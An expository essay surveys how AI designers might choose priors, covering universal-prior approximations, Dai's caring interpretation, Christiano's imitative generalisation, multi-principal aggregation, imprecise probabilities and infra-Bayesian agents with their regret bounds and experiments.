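Two approximations may rule out different sequences. One then gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the other, and the condition for merging fails. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that, if the condition fails, at least one agent must give some probability to the two of them moving towards complete disagreement as they learn the same facts.

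If we required all acceptable approximations to agree on which events have probability zero, they would merge. But each has to rule out some computable sequence, so they would share an assumption about which computable worlds are impossible, and the universal prior was attractive because it made no such assumption. Neth also considers an agent that holds the exact universal prior and uses approximations only to calculate. He doubts this is possible because a physical machine seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

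Neth's result removes the general guarantee that evidence will eventually make the choice of language irrelevant to an AI's predictions. This provably happens for a version of the universal prior that no AI can use, but for the approximations an AI could use, the designer has to show it separately. The result doesn't show that any two approximations will in fact disagree. Two sensible ones might give almost the same predictions on all the data an AI ever receives, and a sequence that contradicts an AI's predictions at every step is unusual, although someone with a copy of the AI could generate one.

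## The view that the prior is a matter of values and should come from people

If neither reason nor evidence is enough to determine one prior, a designer still has to choose one. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) that choosing a prior may be like choosing what to value. We don't usually expect people to prove that their values are the only correct ones. If priors are similar, a Friendly AI should get its prior from the people it serves, just as it should get its goals from them.

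### Four readings of a probability

Dai treated a prior as a set of weights on possible worlds, where a world is a complete history of everything that happens. He had considered four views about what the weights mean:

- Only one world is real, and a weight measures how strongly we believe that it is this one.
- All possible worlds are real, and a weight measures how strongly we believe that we are in this one.
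- Worlds can be more or less real, and a weight measures how real this one is. People sometimes call this quantity "reality fluid".
- All possible worlds are real, and a weight measures how much we care about what happens in this one.

If the weights don't measure how much we care about each world, they have to match some fact about what is real or where we are, and we know nothing about that fact before we observe anything. The prior should therefore represent complete ignorance, but we can't assign equal weights to an infinite list of worlds, and any unequal prior contains information. For example, anyone who inspects a universal prior can work out which universal Turing machine somebody chose to define it, and Dai asked where that information came from.

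One possible answer is that evolution built useful information into our genes. But Dai thought we could trust a prior that came from evolution only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and evolution would then need a prior too.

Weights that measure caring are just as arbitrary, but people accept some arbitrariness in their values. This was Dai's main reason for leaning towards the caring view, although he warned that it adds another hard problem to our existing ones about values. On this view, a probability of 1/2 for heads means you care equally about the versions of yourself that see heads and the versions that see tails. If you didn't care at all about the versions that see heads, you would bet everything on tails, even though you would lose in half the worlds.

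Dai also liked this view because it fits updateless decision theory, which he had proposed earlier the same year. An ordinary Bayesian drops the worlds that the evidence rules out and picks the best action for those that remain. An updateless agent never drops a world. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior, where a policy specifies what to do after every possible series of observations.

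The two methods usually lead to the same actions. "Get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons, and otherwise don't" is a good policy for someone who gives weight to worlds with and without dragons. A person who follows it and has seen no dragons won't get a sword, just as if they had updated.

Weighting worlds by how likely they are and weighting them by how much they matter can lead to different decisions when an agent's choice in one world affects another. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. An ordinary Bayesian who sees tails keeps the $100. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. It knows the coin landed tails, yet it still gives the heads world half the weight. That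 weight can hardly be a belief about how the coin landed, and it looks more like a measure of how much the heads world matters.

### How a prior can trade places with values

The arithmetic of expected utility gives further support to the caring view. An agent scores a policy by adding up, over all worlds x,

Prior(x) × U(x)

where U(x) is the utility of what the policy brings about in world x. Only the product affects the agent's choices. If we multiply a world's prior by some number and divide the utilities in that world by the same number, the agent will act exactly as before.

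Suppose a town will have either a flood or a drought, and an agent can prepare for only one of them. One agent thinks a flood is much more probable but that preparing for a drought would do four times as much good. Another thinks the two are equally probable and that preparing for either would do the same amount of good.

| | Value of preparing for a flood | Value of preparing for a drought |
|---|---|---|
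| Priors 0.8 and 0.2, stakes 1 and 4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Priors 0.5 and 0.5, stakes 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

Neither agent prefers one option to the other. Suppose both then see a forecast that is nine times as probable if a flood is coming. The first agent's probability of a flood rises from 80% to 97%, and the second's rises from 50% to 90%. They still disagree about the probability, but both now value preparing for a flood nine times as much as preparing for a drought. Further evidence will never make them act differently from each other, because it changes both agents' products by the same factor. Likewise, an agent that gives a world a prior of zero acts just like one that doesn't care what happens there.

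Statisticians and economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage and others proved that a coherent agent's choices reveal a unique set of probabilities. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that these probabilities are unique only after we decide which outcomes have the same value in every state of the world.

Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* uses a bet on hyperinflation to show how much the probability we infer from someone's choices can depend on how much we assume a dollar is worth to them in each outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $10 if there is. If we assume a dollar is equally valuable either way, they must think hyperinflation has a probability of about 9%. If we assume hyperinflation makes a dollar worth a hundredth as much, the same choice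 implies a probability of about 91%.

This is awkward for a designer who wants an AI to learn from what people do. Ideally, the AI would correct people's factual mistakes and keep their values, much as we might want a medical decision to use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's values. But someone who refuses a treatment may think its side effects are likely, or may think they are unlikely but dread them. The AI should give the first person better information and respect the second's choice, but it can't tell from the refusal alone which one it is dealing with.

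We can do better by asking hypothetical questions. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987) extends a 1983 result of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, who showed how to recover an agent's probabilities if we also know what it would prefer under other, hypothetical probabilities. In the example of the town, we could ask both agents what they would do if a flood and a drought were equally probable. The first would prepare for a drought, while the second would still be indifferent. This works only if people can set their real beliefs aside when they answer.

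The exchange therefore shows that a designer can't use ordinary choices to tell priors apart from values, but not that priors and values are the same thing. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of an agent can predict all the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A person who expects a flood and a person who thinks a flood would be especially terrible may buy the same number of sandbags, but they are in different states of mind.

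### Getting the prior from people

Dai later applied the idea to Friendly AI. He wrote that even if there is no correct prior, there may be "the right prior for me", which designers could somehow extract and build in. They would then study particular people instead of looking for a natural universal machine. If those people thought it absurd to expect Bigfoot in the next room, the AI would too, and nobody would have to prove that every rational agent must agree.

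The main difficulty is that people don't have a complete prior to extract. Even their simple answers can conflict, as with the person who was 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its opposite. To make these add up to 100%, we could scale both down in proportion, which gives the claim 71.4%, subtract the same amount from each, which gives 72.5%, or trust the first answer and leave it at 75%. The person's own beliefs don't determine which repair is right.

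People also change their minds when they hear arguments. In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considered whether we should stop listening to arguments and fill the gaps in our preferences at random, to behave like ideal agents immediately. He thought this made little sense, though he didn't know what we should do instead. An AI that copied someone's prior on a particular day would similarly lock in opinions that the person might have been about to change.

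In 2020 Christiano proposed a more concrete method, which *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains in a simplified form. Suppose we have many old questions with known answers and want to answer new questions of a different kind. We could train a neural network on the old questions and apply it to the new ones, but it would generalise according to whatever prior the training method built in. A person might generalise more sensibly, but nobody can read billions of examples.

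Christiano's method therefore searches for a set of notes, Z, that a person could use to make the predictions. The person judges how plausible the notes are, and how probable each answer y to a question x would be if the notes were true. The method then looks for the notes that give the highest total for

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y given x and Z) over all the old questions

This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with a human prior and human likelihoods. Suppose one set of notes links changes in a price to the seasons and another links them to the moon, and the person finds the seasonal explanation a thousand times more plausible. Correct answers get a probability of 60% on average with the seasonal notes and 62% with the lunar notes. After 100 questions the seasonal notes have the higher total, but after 300 the lunar notes do. The person's prior affects the conclusion, and the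 person doesn't have to read all the data.

A neural network then learns to imitate the predictions the person makes using the best notes. One reader objected that this reintroduces the network's strange prior. Christiano replied that people can label a random sample of the new questions, so the network only has to imitate people on questions like those it trained on. He conceded that this ensures good answers on average but does not rule out failures too rare to appear in training.

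The search for good notes may also be much harder than ordinary training, and a person with a few pages of notes may predict less well than someone who has studied the data for years. Christiano hoped to use notes as long as a library. AI systems would debate what follows from them and cite short passages to a human judge. *Imitative Generalisation* describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *notes on learning the prior* treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment. Even if the method worked, the AI would share the person's mistakes about which notes are plausible, except where the data corrected them.

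In a comment under Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Dai gave a reason to doubt that designers could fall back on the universal prior. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so the weights it gives to worlds can differ only by a limited amount from those of a universal prior. That limited difference can still be very large, as the comparison of universal machines showed. Because the difference is limited, an agent with a universal prior would seem fairly reasonable to us while acting on the wrong values. Dai thought that we would first have to understand what it means for people to have certain values, given that nobody is born with a utility function.

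### When people's priors conflict

An AI that serves many people has to combine their priors as well as their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

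If the robot compromised by averaging Alice's and Bob's priors and adding up their utilities, it would always split the cake, because a split gives a total of 40 and any other division gives 30. Alice and Bob would each get 20. Both would prefer to tell the robot in advance to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each would then expect 90% of 30, or 27.

Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weighting of the two people's interests can produce this plan. More generally, if a plan can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs, then an AI that follows it must keep changing how much weight it gives each person. After each observation, the AI multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to that observation. If Alice and Bob start out equal, a red cake multiplies Alice's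 weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she then counts nine times as much as he does. After three such observations, she would count 729 times as much.

Alice and Bob would both agree to this, because each expects to win. But it would be a strange way to run an AI for a whole society, because people with poor priors would gradually lose nearly all their say. The mathematics also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's prior and still disagrees. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of the argument, draws another uncomfortable conclusion, that the AI must judge what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs. If Bob's prior made him confident in a useless medicine, the AI would have to count giving it to him as good for him until the evidence overcame his prior.

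According to *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), no Bayesian compromise between two Bayesian agents can respect the preferences they share if its probabilities and values must be identifiable. If its values can vary freely with the state of the world, many compromises become possible, but its preferences then reveal very little about its probabilities or values.

The cake robot seems to be a compromise of this looser kind. Critch and Russell show that it acts like a single agent who thinks a coin toss decided whether the world fits Alice's beliefs or Bob's, and who cares only about Alice in the first case and only about Bob in the second. Its prior and its values depend on each other, so nobody could revise one without changing what the other means.

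### Making decisions without probabilities

Matolcsi, who came up with the Bigfoot example, thinks we should stop using probabilities for some questions. *Probabilities are not the right concept* considers defining a probability as the odds at which someone would take either side of a bet. This definition works for rain, but the hyperinflation example shows that bets in money can be misleading, and other kinds of bet have problems too.

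In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. How probable should she think heads is when she wakes? If she bets on heads at each waking, she breaks even on average when a win pays $2 and a loss costs $1, because she loses twice when the coin lands tails. Those odds imply a probability of 1/3.

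Now suppose she can choose between getting chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting chocolate with some fixed probability. If eating two pieces and forgetting them is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when the fixed probability is 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, she is indifferent at about 0.38. The probability of heads implied by her choice therefore depends on how she values a repeated experience.

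Matolcsi's preferred bet is about whether a happy planet appears far away, where events on Earth can't change its value. But even this bet fails if the question is whether we live in a simulation, since someone would have to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He therefore uses probabilities only for everyday questions.

Choosing an action requires some way of comparing its effects in different worlds. Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) proposes a framework called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. Someone using it lists several ways of distributing concern across worlds and moments, and gives each a weight. Each way of distributing concern can contribute only a limited amount of value. If one has a weight of 2%, then even a perfect outcome by its standards is worth 2% of the total, and learning that there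 are a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise this. The limit prevents a far-fetched possibility of infinite reward from controlling the decision.

Matolcsi gives mathematical simplicity only about 0.1% of the weight. He finds favouring dramatic worlds about as compelling. He also thinks it is cheating to start with a prior that gives weight only to simple worlds, because simplicity appeals to us after we have seen physics succeed. In his view, we should start with a broader prior and treat the success of physics as evidence.

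To decide whether this means he should prepare for dragons, he asks how much his actions can affect each kind of world. What he sees around him fits simple physical laws, so he can affect simple worlds directly. He could affect a dramatic world from here only if some odd story were true, perhaps one about a deity that raises its heirs in orderly places. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1% as well, then cuts this by three quarters because they are contrived. The remaining 99.9% of his concern adds about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% from simple worlds, so about four fifths of his influence is on simple worlds. This rises to about 99% after he allows for the importance of the present time and for how little he knows about what a deity would want. He says the numbers are "kind of made up".

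The framework can also replace a probability in physics. Suppose two theories seem equally good, and each implies that there are a million worlds. Under theory A, all of them can support life, but under theory B only one can, and B doesn't predict which. Under one common rule, which is to count the inhabited worlds, B is about a million times less probable than A. Matolcsi gives a relative weight of 0.5 to all inhabited worlds taken together, nearly all of which belong to A. He gives 0.05 to the inhabited worlds of A alone and 0.05 to those of B alone. He would then bet on B as if its probability were 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or 8.3%.

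If Matolcsi had doubled the two smaller weights, the answer would have been 14%. He worries that someone could adjust the weights until they got the answer they wanted. The same worry applies to an AI. Its designers could ask people for their weights, but most people have never thought about how much they care about inhabited worlds under theory B. Matolcsi expects to work out his own weights properly only after long reflection, along with the rest of his values.

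### Whether a prior can be mistaken

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked Dai why, if a prior is a matter of values, we shouldn't choose one in which everything turns out well. The commenter argued that if there is no fact about which world is real, it would be silly to keep a prior that favours simple laws, since horrible things can happen to us in a simple world.

Dai answered that we don't choose our values for convenience. Nobody changes their utility function to give everything infinite value, he argued, and we have no more reason to change a prior that already expresses what we care about. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, he said, they must already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point.

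It is a good answer for people who already have ordinary priors, but it doesn't help with someone whose prior is strange. The lottery player discussed earlier gave their own ticket a 90% chance of winning when the right figure was one in a hundred million. Because a difference in priors can be traded for a difference in values, this person acts just like someone who has the right probability but cares about 900 million times as much about the worlds where the ticket wins as about the worlds where it loses. On the caring view, the player has an unusual preference and has made no mistake, but most of us would say the player is wrong about the ticket.

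A commenter under *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected to calling predictions a kind of caring. The commenter expects the sun to rise because the principles behind induction seem intuitive, not out of greater care for worlds where it rises. Predictions and caring may both lack an objective proof, but that doesn't make them the same thing. Two other commenters were discussing Solomonoff induction, not caring, but their remarks suggest how a prior could be mistaken. One denied that a probability is a guess at what Solomonoff induction would output. When we estimate the chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, we are guessing whether Bigfoot is there. The other thought it easier to dismiss a friend's estimate by examining how the friend reached it than by consulting Solomonoff's prior. Our doubts depend on experience of many rooms, while the friend's estimate may come from a habit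 of magical thinking. We normally criticise beliefs this way, though it works only if we already trust experience.

The caring view also makes some disagreements harder to settle. In a comment under Benya's post, the user kokotajlod imagined a society divided over which simplicity prior to use, whose two sides expected different results from a huge particle collider. If the priors are values, the experiment can't show that either side was wrong. The losing side could say that it had made no prediction and had turned out to live in a more complicated world than the ones it cared about most. The same defence could protect almost any theory, including one about a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter.

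Scott Garrabrant, who defended the caring view in that discussion, accepted no objective difference between his position and the teapot believer's. He compared this to morality, where he would still think killing is bad without an objective proof. But he also said that if someone proved an objective measure over worlds existed, that measure would replace his own weights. This suggests to me that he was using the weights at least partly as estimates, since people don't normally stop caring about something when they learn how probable it is.

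The forum post *PSA* (2026) also objects that our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences, and looks for a way to avoid choosing weights. It suggests using number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, so that we could directly add up what happens in every possible world. But the answer would depend on the order in which we added the worlds. The post suggests that a universal Turing machine might supply the order, but then someone would again have to choose the machine.

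## The view that an agent should not rely on a single prior

Whether a designer takes the prior from a rule, a programming language or people, the AI ends up with one set of starting probabilities. Some researchers want to avoid depending so heavily on a single prior. An agent could keep many priors and look for actions that work acceptably under all of them, or it could use a method with a guarantee for every possible sequence of events. Both approaches can limit the damage from a bad prior, but someone still has to make a choice much like choosing a prior.

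### Choosing with a set of priors

Suppose an AI must choose between a bet that gives 10 points if some event happens and nothing otherwise, and a safe option that gives 4. An ordinary Bayesian that assigns the event a probability of 50% values the bet at 5 points and takes it. But if the evidence only narrows the probability to between 30% and 70%, the bet is worth between 3 and 7 points, and it is less clear what the AI should do.

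The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such an agent to a committee. Each member has an exact prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the committee's opinion is the whole set of its members' probabilities. In the medical example, the doctors who started at 1% and 10% could be the most extreme members of one committee.

The usual argument for sets comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Yet the choices aren't foolish. Somebody who makes both preferred bets is certain to win exactly one of them. A set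 of priors can explain the pattern, since red has a probability of exactly 1/3 while blue could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. (Some economists think people simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown part, which an ordinary Bayesian could suspect too.)

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule for acting on such a set:

value of an action = the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it

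The agent chooses the action with the highest value. The bet's worst case is 3, so the safe option wins.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from conditions on preferences. Suppose we add a bet that pays 10 if the event doesn't happen. Its worst-case expected payoff is also 3. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets, its expected payoff is 5 whatever the probability of the event. Under standard theory, mixing two equally good options can't produce a better one, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions allow it. They proved that any agent whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if it had a set of priors and judged every action by its worst case. The theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, so a designer can't use it to decide which set an AI ought to have.

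Other rules are less cautious. Under maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, an agent rejects an action only if another available action is better under every prior in the set. The bet is better than the safe option at 70% and worse at 30%, so the agent may choose either. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an action only if it is best under at least one prior. The two rules can give different results once there are three options, and Bradley's thesis on scientific uncertainty describes Walley's as the more permissive.

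| Option | Value at 30% | Value at 50% | Value at 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Bet against the event | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The worst-case rule chooses the safe option. Levi's rule forbids it, because under every prior at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more. Maximality allows all three options, because neither bet is better than the safe option under every prior. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the bets, doing so is worth 5 under every prior, and all three rules then reject the safe option. A cautious agent's choice can therefore depend on whether its designers let it choose at random.

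*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that these rules still average over outcomes, so an agent using them may accept a severe risk whose probability it knows. For example, suppose an option gains 6 points 99.9% of the time and loses 1,000 points otherwise. Its expected value is about 5 under every prior, so the worst-case rule prefers it to a certain 4.

### Why Kosoy does not average the set

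Averaging the priors would avoid these problems. If the agent gives equal weight to 30%, 50% and 70%, the average is 50% and it takes the bet. But the agent is then an ordinary Bayesian with one prior, and it can no longer make Ellsberg's choices.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has another reason for not averaging. An AI can't hold a complete and exact description of a world that contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complicated, so its hypotheses don't include the truth. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position and presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, so it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

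Kosoy explained the problem with averaging in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose an agent sees a stream of bits and has a good theory of the even-numbered ones but no idea what determines the odd-numbered ones. Averaging over all the possibilities for the odd bits gives the agent a definite prediction about them, which may be wrong. Kosoy argued that such a mistake can stop the agent from learning the truth about the even bits.

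Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on all the data together, so an agent can come to favour a hypothesis that is worse at predicting part of the data. Suppose hypothesis A gives the correct even bit a probability of 90% and the correct odd bit 50%, while hypothesis B gives them 60% and 80%. For each pair of bits, A's score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. An agent that starts with equal confidence in both will favour B by about 635 to 1 after 100 pairs, even though A is much better on the even bits. A Bayesian could add a hypothesis that combines the best parts of A and B, but somebody has to think of it first. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "the even bits follow A and the odd bits could be anything", which only the even bits can count against. If this hypothesis is true, the agent can count on at least the worst-case value of its plan, whatever the odd bits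 are.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a case in which an agent with a reasonable prior keeps making bad predictions however much data it sees. The agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. By the end of each long run, about two thirds of all tosses so far have matched that run, so the agent gives the same outcome a probability of about 2/3 on the next toss. The coin then switches to the other outcome, and the agent's estimate takes about a third of the new run to get back to 50%. Each run is twice as long as the last, so this takes about twice as long each time.

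In Gelb's other example, the agent faces an opponent, Omega, who is very good at predicting people. Omega has two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. The correct answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, and he may decline to play. Bob assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on which answer he gives, so the game looks favourable to him. But Omega asks whichever question Bob will get wrong, if there is one. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Any answer loses money in the worst case, so she declines.

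A Bayesian who suspected what Omega was doing would also decline the bet. To do so, Bob would have to accept that someone offering a generous bet may have picked the question carefully, which is less odd than Gelb says. The example shows that sets of priors protect an agent that has failed to think of the right hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian must lose.

### Evidence that widens the set

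Updating every prior in a set separately can have a strange effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about some claim X. Someone who knows the answer writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, and covers the markings that show which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" facing up. If you had been 90% sure of X, you should now be 90% sure of heads. But if your priors for X run from 0 to 1, your probabilities for heads now do too. The same thing happens if "not X" faces up. Before you looked, your probability for heads was exactly 1/2, and you knew that looking would spread it over the whole range from 0 to 1.

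This matters when the agent has to act. It might be offered a choice between 10 points if the coin landed heads and 4 points for certain. Before looking, it values the bet at 5 and takes it. After looking, the bet's worst-case value is 0, so it takes the 4 points. It would then prefer not to look, and might even give up points to avoid free information. An ordinary Bayesian never has to do so, because free information that affects nothing else can't lower its expected utility.

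Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not unique to sets of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a group of reasonable people with different priors for X would also start out agreeing about heads and then disagree after seeing the evidence. This comparison makes dilation less mysterious, but the agent still has a reason to avoid the evidence.

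Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by changing how the agent updates. When the agent sees "X", it keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if it had seen "not X". If x is the probability of X under one of its priors, betting after "X" contributes 5x to the plan's expected value and betting after "not X" contributes 5(1 − x), so the total is 5 under every prior. Switching to the safe option after seeing "X" changes the total to 2 + 5(1 − x), which is only 2 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its original plan and bets.

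Like Dai's updateless agent, an infra-Bayesian agent takes account of possibilities it knows did not happen. Kosoy acknowledged in the interview that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule. Infra-Bayesianism put the rule in a different mathematical form and combined it with the theory of agents that learn by acting.

### What infra-Bayesian agents can achieve

Researchers usually measure such agents by their regret, which is how much worse they do than the best strategy in some comparison class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with the best worst-case value that the true hypothesis allows:

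regret after T rounds = T × (best worst-case value) − the agent's expected total reward

If the true hypothesis only narrows the event's probability to between 30% and 70%, and the agent must choose between the original bet and the safe option, the target is 4 points a round. An agent that always takes the safe option has no regret, even if the probability is really 70% and the bet would have averaged 7 points a round.

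The agent can still do better in an easy world if one of its hypotheses describes that world. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis "the probability is between 60% and 70%", which is also true. The bet then has a worst case of 6, and an agent with low regret under every true hypothesis has to average about 6. The performance the agent can guarantee therefore depends on which hypotheses its designers included.

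Appel and Kosoy found conditions under which average regret per round falls to zero at a reasonable rate. For one standard kind of problem, in which the agent moves between a limited number of states, they showed that total regret can grow with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas the earlier bound grew with the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. However, their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computing.

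Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast method for a simpler case, in which rewards and constraints follow linear equations. The basic version of their learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible for each action. It tries any action for which it has no such outcomes, and otherwise picks the action with the best worst case in the region. It repeats the action many times and averages the results to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Over T rounds, this version's regret grows as T to the power 2/3, while a refined version's grows as the square root of T, which is about the best possible. But Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so a fast learner for them would also solve many problems that computer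 scientists think have no fast solution.

Prediction has limits of this kind too. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a learner that may give several possible answers at once, using hypotheses that also allow several. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best guaranteed limit on its mistakes over N rounds is a constant, the square root of N, or N itself, which is worthless as a guarantee, depending on the class of hypotheses.

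In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with few possible outcomes. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to find out which was which. In a dangerous world, the lever that gave points more often also sometimes took away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever gave points more often, but none for whether the world was dangerous.

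| Type of world in the test | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% dangerous | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% dangerous | Bayesian with a 99% prior for danger | 9.6 |
| 99% dangerous | Bayesian with a 1% prior for danger | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian with a 1% prior for danger | 0.4 |

In a dangerous world, each pull of the dangerous lever lowered the score by 9.6 points on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, while the misinformed Bayesian pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer lever lowered the score by 0.4 points, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it 99 times, giving up nearly all the benefit of the better lever to avoid a nonexistent danger.

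The Bayesian did badly in the dangerous world because its prior was extremely wrong. On these figures, a Bayesian that knew which lever gave more reward would avoid that lever if it assigned danger a probability above 4%. A designer who could give the agent a roughly sensible prior would get the same protection, and the agent could still learn that the world was safe.

In another test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that the first lever would pay between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%, and that the rates could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever because its worst case was better. It would do so even if the first paid more a thousand times in a row. Aryal and colleagues consider this behavior correct, since an opponent might be making the first lever look attractive. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform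 prior would also have chosen the second lever. The agent's regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so this first version did not achieve the slower growth that the theory allows.

### Where the set comes from

The choice of a set of priors can matter as much as the choice of a single prior. In the first example, an agent using the worst-case rule takes the safe option if the lowest allowed probability is 39% and the bet if it is 41%. The objection that a single prior of 40% is falsely precise also seems to apply to a lower limit of 40%.

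We could use a set of sets of priors, but that would have boundaries too. We could also assign probabilities to the priors in the set, but averaging the priors with those weights brings back a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is that we should make our model of belief only as complicated as the job requires. This is sensible for a person modelling one problem, but an AI needs a set that covers every problem it might meet, and its designers can't check in each case whether the boundaries are reasonable.

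A very wide set of priors doesn't solve the problem, because it can prevent learning altogether, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose an agent's set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that a patient has a disease, and a positive test multiplies the odds of disease by nine under each prior. Every probability from 0 to 1 is still the posterior for some prior in the set, so the agent's range is the same after the test as before.

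An agent can use a set of priors to predict coin tosses. If the set includes every beta prior, Beta(a, b), the agent's probabilities of heads will range from almost 0% to almost 100% after any number of tosses, because some of those priors outweigh the data. If the set includes only priors for which a + b = 2, which count for as much as two tosses, the probabilities still start out across that range, but after 30 heads in 100 tosses they lie between 29.4% and 31.4%. If a + b = 1,000, they lie between 2.7% and 93.6% after the same tosses. The agent can therefore start in near-total ignorance and still learn, but someone has to choose a + b, which determines how fast it learns.

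Philosophers disagree about how serious belief inertia is. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it is a general problem for sets that include every prior compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids it. The coin example supports both claims, because a set can avoid inertia by leaving out some priors, but the evidence alone doesn't determine which to leave out.

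Sets of priors can also leave an agent with too little guidance. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the second does the opposite. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But if your priors for heads run from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet alone could be anything from −10 to 15. Maximality then allows you to refuse both bets, and the worst-case rule requires you to refuse both if you consider them separately. Only an agent that knows both offers are coming can compare whole plans and find that accepting both is better than refusing both under every prior.

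The worst-case rule can fail to guide even an agent that plans ahead. If the agent's set contains a hypothesis under which everything of value is lost whatever the agent does, every action has the same worst case. A designer would have to leave such hypotheses out or give them limited weight. Infra-Bayesian agents can give them limited weight by assigning ordinary probabilities to partial hypotheses, but those probabilities are again a prior.

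### Guarantees for every sequence of events

Another approach starts with a list of advisers, which researchers call experts. An expert might be a person, a statistical model or a simple rule such as "predict whatever happened last time". The agent aims to do almost as well as the best expert, whatever happens, without having to assign a probability to any of them being right.

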